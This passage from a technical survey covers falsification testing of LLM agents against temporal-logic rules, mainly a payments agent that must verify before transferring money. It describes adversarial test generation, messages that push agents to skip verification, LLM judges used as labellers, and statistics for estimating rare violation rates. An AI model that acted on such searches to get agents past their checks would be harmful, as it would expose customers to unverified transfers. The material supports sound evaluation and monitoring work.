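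Swapping the names of the throttle and the brake would be a useful addition. A model that relies on names would press the wrong pedal first, and the number of simulations it needs to recover would show how well it learns from the scores. The 2026 competition also has five automatically generated systems with outputs called b, b1 and b2. Uniform sampling never falsified the rules for three of them, so those three are hard enough to test how well a model searches without help from names.

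### Replacing the pedal settings with a message

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published system that minimises a graded temporal-logic score over prompts. Several systems come close. The attack agent of Fu and colleagues uses temporal formulas to revise its attacks, but the formulas give it only a yes-or-no result. Srikanth and colleagues give each instruction a graded score, and Chakraborty and colleagues score each prompt setting, but neither group uses a temporal formula.

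*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts test messages to the results of earlier ones. A language model extracts policy statements from an agent's replies, for example that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. It then writes tests by combining a statement with an instruction such as "omit one required input". One experiment had 11,466 possible pairs and a limit of 400 attempts, so an algorithm learned from earlier attempts which instructions to prefer. It used two results from each attempt: whether the pair produced a test, and whether a language-model judge returned pass, fail or inconclusive. The tests found all eight planted faults in an airline agent and four of eight in a retail agent. An earlier tool found five and two, but ran fewer than a third as many tests. An agent that nearly breaks its policy still passes, so the algorithm can't learn which tests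 came close to exposing a fault.

To adapt LLM-Falsifier to the payments agent, a tester would have to replace most of its components:

| Component | Car | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Speed limit in STL | No transfer before a verification, in LTLf |
| Description | Signal names and ranges | Tool descriptions and the sender's role |
| Proposed input | Ten numbers | A message |
| Check on the input | Range of each number | Judgement of what the message asks for |
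| Simulator | Model of the car | The agent, with simulated tools that the tester can reset |
| Score | Margin in speed | Risk of a transfer before a verification |
| Trace in the prompt | Speeds at the control points | Calls, arguments and results |
| Critical time | Moment of highest speed | Decision with the highest risk |
| Confirmation | One simulation | Repeated runs of the same message |

The score and the critical time can't carry over unchanged, because in every run that obeys the payments rule, all the candidates in the until clause tie at −1. The critical time is therefore always step 1, whatever the agent did later.

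The estimated probability of a transfer at each decision before the first verification would provide both a risk for the run and a critical time. If the probability is 0.1% at the start and 8% after the lookup, the run's risk is 8% and its critical time is the decision after the lookup. The next prompt to the proposing model can include what the agent had read at that point. The monitor still has to check the formula separately, since a positive risk is not a violation.

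Letting the proposing model read the rule could cause a problem. In the transmission tests, gpt-oss-20b typically negated the formula and then looked for inputs that would make the negation true. For the speed limit, this method leads to full throttle, which is a fair test. For the payments rule, it leads most directly to a message asking the agent to transfer first and verify later, which reveals nothing about mistakes in routine work. To find those mistakes, a tester would have to forbid such requests in the proposing model's prompt and check every message, or leave the rule out of the prompt.

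Some evidence suggests that a language model can improve text when it has a graded score. Hu and colleagues also had the Claude models propose molecules, written as strings of characters, in 23 tasks. With 210 evaluations per task, the ten best molecules from Opus 5 scored 0.596 on average. GenMol, a model trained on molecules, scored 0.590, and ExLLM, which builds a more elaborate search around a language model, scored 0.738. In the four tasks they show in detail, the models did better in one continuing conversation than with a new prompt at each step, the method LLM-Falsifier uses. But unlike a molecule's score, which is always the same, an agent's response to the same message may vary.

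The model that proposes messages would account for a smaller share of the computation than it does for the car. If each run involves three decisions and the tester repeats the riskiest one 50 times, testing 100 messages requires 5,300 decisions by the agent and only 100 proposals.

The four prompt versions would also be a good test of the new loop, with an added control in which the tester shuffles the scores among past messages. If the search finds violations just as quickly with shuffled scores, the proposing model is relying on general knowledge of how agents fail rather than the scores.

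## Random agents, mistaken labels and what a violation proves

If the payments agent makes one transfer without a verification, the claim that it never does so is false, however many later runs obey the rule. With the simulated car, the same pedal settings produce the same drive, so a violation will also happen again when the run is repeated. But a language model agent may break the rule once and then obey it in the next 999 runs on the same message.

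Greedy decoding (temperature 0) does not solve this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2 (all 2025) ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, with two agent frameworks and at two temperatures. With one framework at temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview still solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the run. Rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which token has the highest probability. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

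### The rate for one message and the share of messages

Let p(x) be the violation rate of message x, the probability that a run of the agent on x breaks the formula. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the same quantity for single answers and find that many prompts have a small rate above zero. They measure the share of messages whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold. The share that could ever cause a violation is not very informative, since it may be close to 100%.

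Two invented agents show why the distinction matters. Agent A breaks the rule in 1% of runs, whatever the message. Agent B always breaks it on one message in a hundred and never on the others. If every message is equally common, both agents make the same number of unverified transfers on average. Running one random message 100 times has a 63% chance of exposing agent A but only a 1% chance of exposing agent B. A search over wordings can find the messages that make agent B break the rule, but for agent A every wording is equally likely to cause a violation.

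A tester who reports that "40 messages broke the agent" also has to say whether a message counts if any run produces a violation or only if every run does. If a message has a 20% violation rate, at least one of five runs will produce a violation 67% of the time, but all five will do so only 0.03% of the time.

### What 100 clean runs rule out

Suppose a message produces no violation in 100 independent runs. If its violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3%. In general, n clean runs give a bound of roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Even at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 customers sending the message would lead to about ten unverified transfers.

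The calculation fails if the runs are not independent. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, notes that some providers store responses to identical inputs and that a model may change during a test. If the provider returns one stored response 100 times, the tester has seen only one run.

The bound also applies only to the message that was tested. Running 100 different messages once each gives a 3% bound on the average rate over the population they came from, but some message in that population could still fail every time. A larger sample is more likely to include such a message. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that as the number of sampled prompts increases, the worst prompt's failure rate p grows in such a way that −log p tends to follow a power law.

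In an invented example, −log p (with natural logarithms) is 10 for the worst of 100 messages and 8 for the worst of 1,000, where p is the violation rate. If it kept shrinking by a fifth with each tenfold increase in the number of messages, it would be 6.4 for the worst of 10,000 and 5.12 for the worst of 100,000. The corresponding violation rates are 0.005%, 0.03%, 0.17% and 0.6%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest rates in a sample. They tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku (both 2024) and their base models, using samples of at most 1,000 prompts to predict the highest rate among up to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method is useful for deciding whether a rare failure is likely to appear in deployment, but it requires later prompts to come from the same population as the sample. That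 condition does not hold when a falsifier or an attacker searches for prompts outside that population.

### The worst message needs fresh runs

A search that keeps the message with the most violations also favours messages that produced extra violations by chance. Suppose 200 messages all have a true violation rate of 5%, and the tester runs each of them 20 times. The average message produces one violation. There is a 96% chance that at least one message produces four or more, an apparent rate of at least 20%, even though its true rate is 5%. Searches with very few runs per input, such as Q-DEG's with four attempts per scene, are especially prone to this error.

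The remedy is to choose the message first, discard the runs that led to the choice, and estimate its violation rate from new runs. If the four violations were luck, 100 new runs will produce about five violations. Testing several chosen messages requires a further correction, because each test is another chance of a false positive. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which for ten tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

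### Stopping a test early

Fresh runs cost money, so it helps to stop once the answer is clear. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts. A test passes if the whole confidence interval for the success rate is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If the required rate is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the test is inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200.

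A tester can't simply recompute such an interval after every run and stop when it looks favourable, because each look is another chance of error. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows for repeated looks. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the violation rate is 10% and that it is 20%, and keeps a running total:

- After a run that obeys the rule, add log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118.
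- After a violation, add log(0.2/0.1) = +0.693.

With a 5% risk of failing an acceptable agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, the agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches +2.89. An agent can pass after twenty clean runs in a row or fail after five violations in a row. Each violation cancels about six clean runs. The test takes about 54 runs on average under either hypothesis, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for the two hypotheses, but the second figure does not follow from the paper's formula.) Stricter requirements take more runs. Telling a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 1% requires at least 249 runs if all of them are clean.

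Bhardwaj compared testing methods on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick (all 2025 or 2026) in shopping, customer-support and programming tasks. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. But every agent succeeded in every run, and an agent that never fails always reaches the stopping boundary after the same number of runs. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the test detects an agent that has got worse.

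The paper also compares traces by features such as the tools used and the number of steps. It reports in one place that this detected 86% of behavioural changes, and in another that it detected 79%. No known fault was introduced into the agents, so it is unclear what these detections mean.

### Putting the probability into the rule

A requirement can state the tolerated risk itself. *Probabilistic signal temporal logic* adds an operator for this to STL. In Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, an example requires a vehicle to keep a safe distance over the next ten seconds with probability at least 0.99:

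P≥0.99[G[0,10](distance ≥ minimum)]

This formula concerns the whole distribution of traces, so no single trace satisfies or violates it. The SENTIL monitor takes a sensor reading, uses a model of the sensor's noise to generate many possible signals, computes the ordinary robustness score of each, and counts how many are positive. In one simulated drive, a car stayed within the required 0.3 metres of its intended line, so an ordinary monitor of its position reported no violation, but the estimated probability of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds fell to 0.94. The car slowed down, and the probability was back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds.

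Quansah and Bonnah also tested the statistical methods on artificial data with known probabilities. With 100 samples per estimate, nominal 95% Wilson intervals, the type that Bhardwaj uses, contained the true value in 93.6% to 96.7% of trials. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson intervals contained it in 95.6% to 98.2%. The sequential test had error rates of 4.8% and 4.9% against a target of 5%.

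The tool is designed for numeric systems, but the operator would also suit the payments agent. The rule would become P≥0.99[NOT((NOT verify) U transfer)], and a counterexample would be a message with a violation rate above 1%. One bad run would no longer be enough to show this, but four violations in 50 fresh runs would be, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 3% to 19%. It takes 299 runs without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that a message's rate is below 1%.

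This rule gives a search even less guidance than the original, because its score is +∞ if the probability meets the requirement and −∞ otherwise. A tester who wants a graded score can use the estimated probability minus 0.99.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

All of these calculations assume that the monitor has the correct truth value for each predicate at every step. The *labelling function*, which assigns these values, can read a tool call from a log without error. But deciding whether the agent "told the customer about the fee" requires interpretation, and testers often use a language model for this.

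Repeated runs average out random labelling mistakes but not systematic ones. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) put one language-model agent into a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The model had to decide whether its neighbours were similar to it, for instance whether someone who says the sky is beautiful shares its liking for blue. Qwen3.5 0.8B (2026) got this example wrong in all six attempts, while the 4B and 9B versions passed every check. With the 4B version, 20 simulations gave 95% intervals no wider than 0.1. A model that repeats the same mistake could produce an equally narrow interval around the wrong value.

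Running the labeller several times on the same stored traces isolates its random errors. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this with a language-model judge. The measured success rates of GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 (both 2026) had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points, about the same as when the agents were rerun. To find systematic errors, the tester has to compare the labels with the truth.

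Small errors add up over a long trace. Take a rule of the form G(NOT bad event) and a labeller that wrongly reports the bad event at 2% of steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

Keeping the risk for the whole run below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step. For an "eventually" rule, the same mistake can hide a real violation instead of producing a false one. If the agent never makes a required disclosure, the labeller still has a 64% chance of reporting one somewhere in the run.

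False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. If five of 1,000 runs contain a violation, this labeller also flags about 633 of the other 995, so fewer than 1% of the flagged runs contain a real violation. A search that rewards violations will then mostly find labelling errors, just as it can exploit a badly placed embedding threshold. The errors are rarely independent. If the labeller gets a phrase wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so false alarms concentrate in certain runs and the search can exploit that pattern.

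### Labelling and temporal reasoning as separate tasks

A tester might instead give a language model the whole trace and the rule and ask whether the trace satisfies the rule. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) compared this with having the model label each step and a program evaluate the formula.

After every step, the program rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the payments rule, the rewritten formulas correspond to the automaton states Unverified, Verified and Violated. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labels are perfect, no continuation of the run can reverse a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied". In their experiments, they reset the monitor after each verdict, much as SafeManip does after a recovery.

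They first tested both approaches on logs from agents in three simulated environments: a delivery company with 27 rules, a kitchen with four and a science laboratory with five. One kitchen rule required the agent to examine an item directly after taking it. The models used as judges and labellers ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025). As labellers, the models were right 98% to 99% of the time in the laboratory, 87% to 99% in the kitchen and only 77% to 79% in the delivery company.

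Labelling combined with the program had the highest F1 score throughout, and small labellers did better than the largest models acting as judges. In one condition, Alamdari and colleagues gave the judges the true predicates at every step, but this did not reliably improve their verdicts. So the judges must have had difficulty with the temporal pattern as well as with the individual facts.

A second experiment removed labelling almost entirely. The traces were lists of random observations, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer, and the models had to say whether each list satisfied a rule. Half of the lists did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple rule required event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree with 16 possible sequences of events.

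With the simple rule, smaller models became less accurate once about ten steps separated A from B, and their accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing as the gap grew towards 1,000. The strongest models stayed accurate with the simple rule but became less accurate with the complex one. Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20, or describing more objects at each step, had similar effects. Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula itself reliably helped.

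These results support using a program for the temporal part, with some reservations. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and they had to answer without tools. A current model that can run code could write its own checker. The first experiment also took its correct answers from the same program, given perfect labels, so if a formula differed from the ordinary-language rule the judges read, they lost points for following the rule as written.

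### When the formula is wrong

Such differences are easy to introduce. One of the rules in Alamdari and colleagues' tests of wording is that whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle does. The formula is

G(square → ((NOT fox) U circle)).

Suppose a square appears and neither a fox nor a circle ever follows. Most people would say this obeys the rule, but it violates the formula, just as a run that ended with a cup still in the gripper violated the robot's stable-grasp rule. The paper's precise English version states that the circle must eventually appear, while the informal version omits this. With the same kind of formula, a payments rule that forbids transfers after a failed check "until a manager approves" is violated if the agent sensibly stops and no manager ever approves. "Weak until" again removes the problem.

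A falsifier will tend to find such cases, because they are often the easiest way to get a negative score. The counterexample is then evidence against the formula, not the agent. Before a search, the tester can write a few short traces with known verdicts, including one in which the agent stops early, and check that the monitor returns those verdicts. People should also review formulas generated by a language model, since LogiSafetyBench's reviewers rejected about a quarter of the generated formulas.

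Other rules are satisfied because nothing happens. Another example in the paper says that no green item may occur between a fox and a star:

G((fox AND NOT star AND F star) → ((NOT green) U star)).

If no star follows the fox, the condition before the arrow is false, and the trace satisfies the formula however many green items it contains. The same happens if the recording stops before the star appears.

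Counting triggered events, as SafeManip does, shows how many runs tested a rule. Suppose 100 runs produce no violation of a rule about what the agent does after a failed verification, but a verification failed in only eight of them. Only those eight runs tested the rule, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate after a failed verification is 31%, rather than the 3% that 100 such runs would give.

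Some requirements cannot be fully translated into temporal logic. Alamdari and colleagues mention a rule that an agent must greet customers warmly. A formula can specify when the greeting must come, but someone still has to decide what counts as warm.

### Reporting a counterexample

Runs that end without a verdict should be counted too, because leaving them out can hide violations if the messages that cause an agent to make mistakes also make it crash. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested the software behind car touchscreens. When the researchers repeated six scenarios five times each, the verdicts the agent reached were consistent, and most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error.

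The following checklist covers what a reader needs to reproduce a violation and judge its importance. The right-hand column gives an invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, test date, temperature, system prompt, tool definitions and starting data |
| Rule | The requirement in ordinary language, its LTLf formula and the exact meaning of each predicate |
| Input | The full message and the sender's role; the message does not ask the agent to skip the check |
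| Trace | All calls with arguments and results; a transfer at step 2 with no earlier verification |
| Labels | Taken from the call log; a person checked the violating step |
| Search | 200 messages with 20 runs each; this message had 5 violations |
| Fresh runs | 100 runs: 7 violations, 90 without a violation, 3 incomplete |
| Violation rate | 7 of 97 complete runs (95% interval 3.5% to 14.2%); 10 of 100 if every incomplete run counts as a violation |
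| Opportunity | The agent made a transfer in 88 of the 97 complete runs |
| Comparison | A plain wording of the same request caused no violation in 100 runs |
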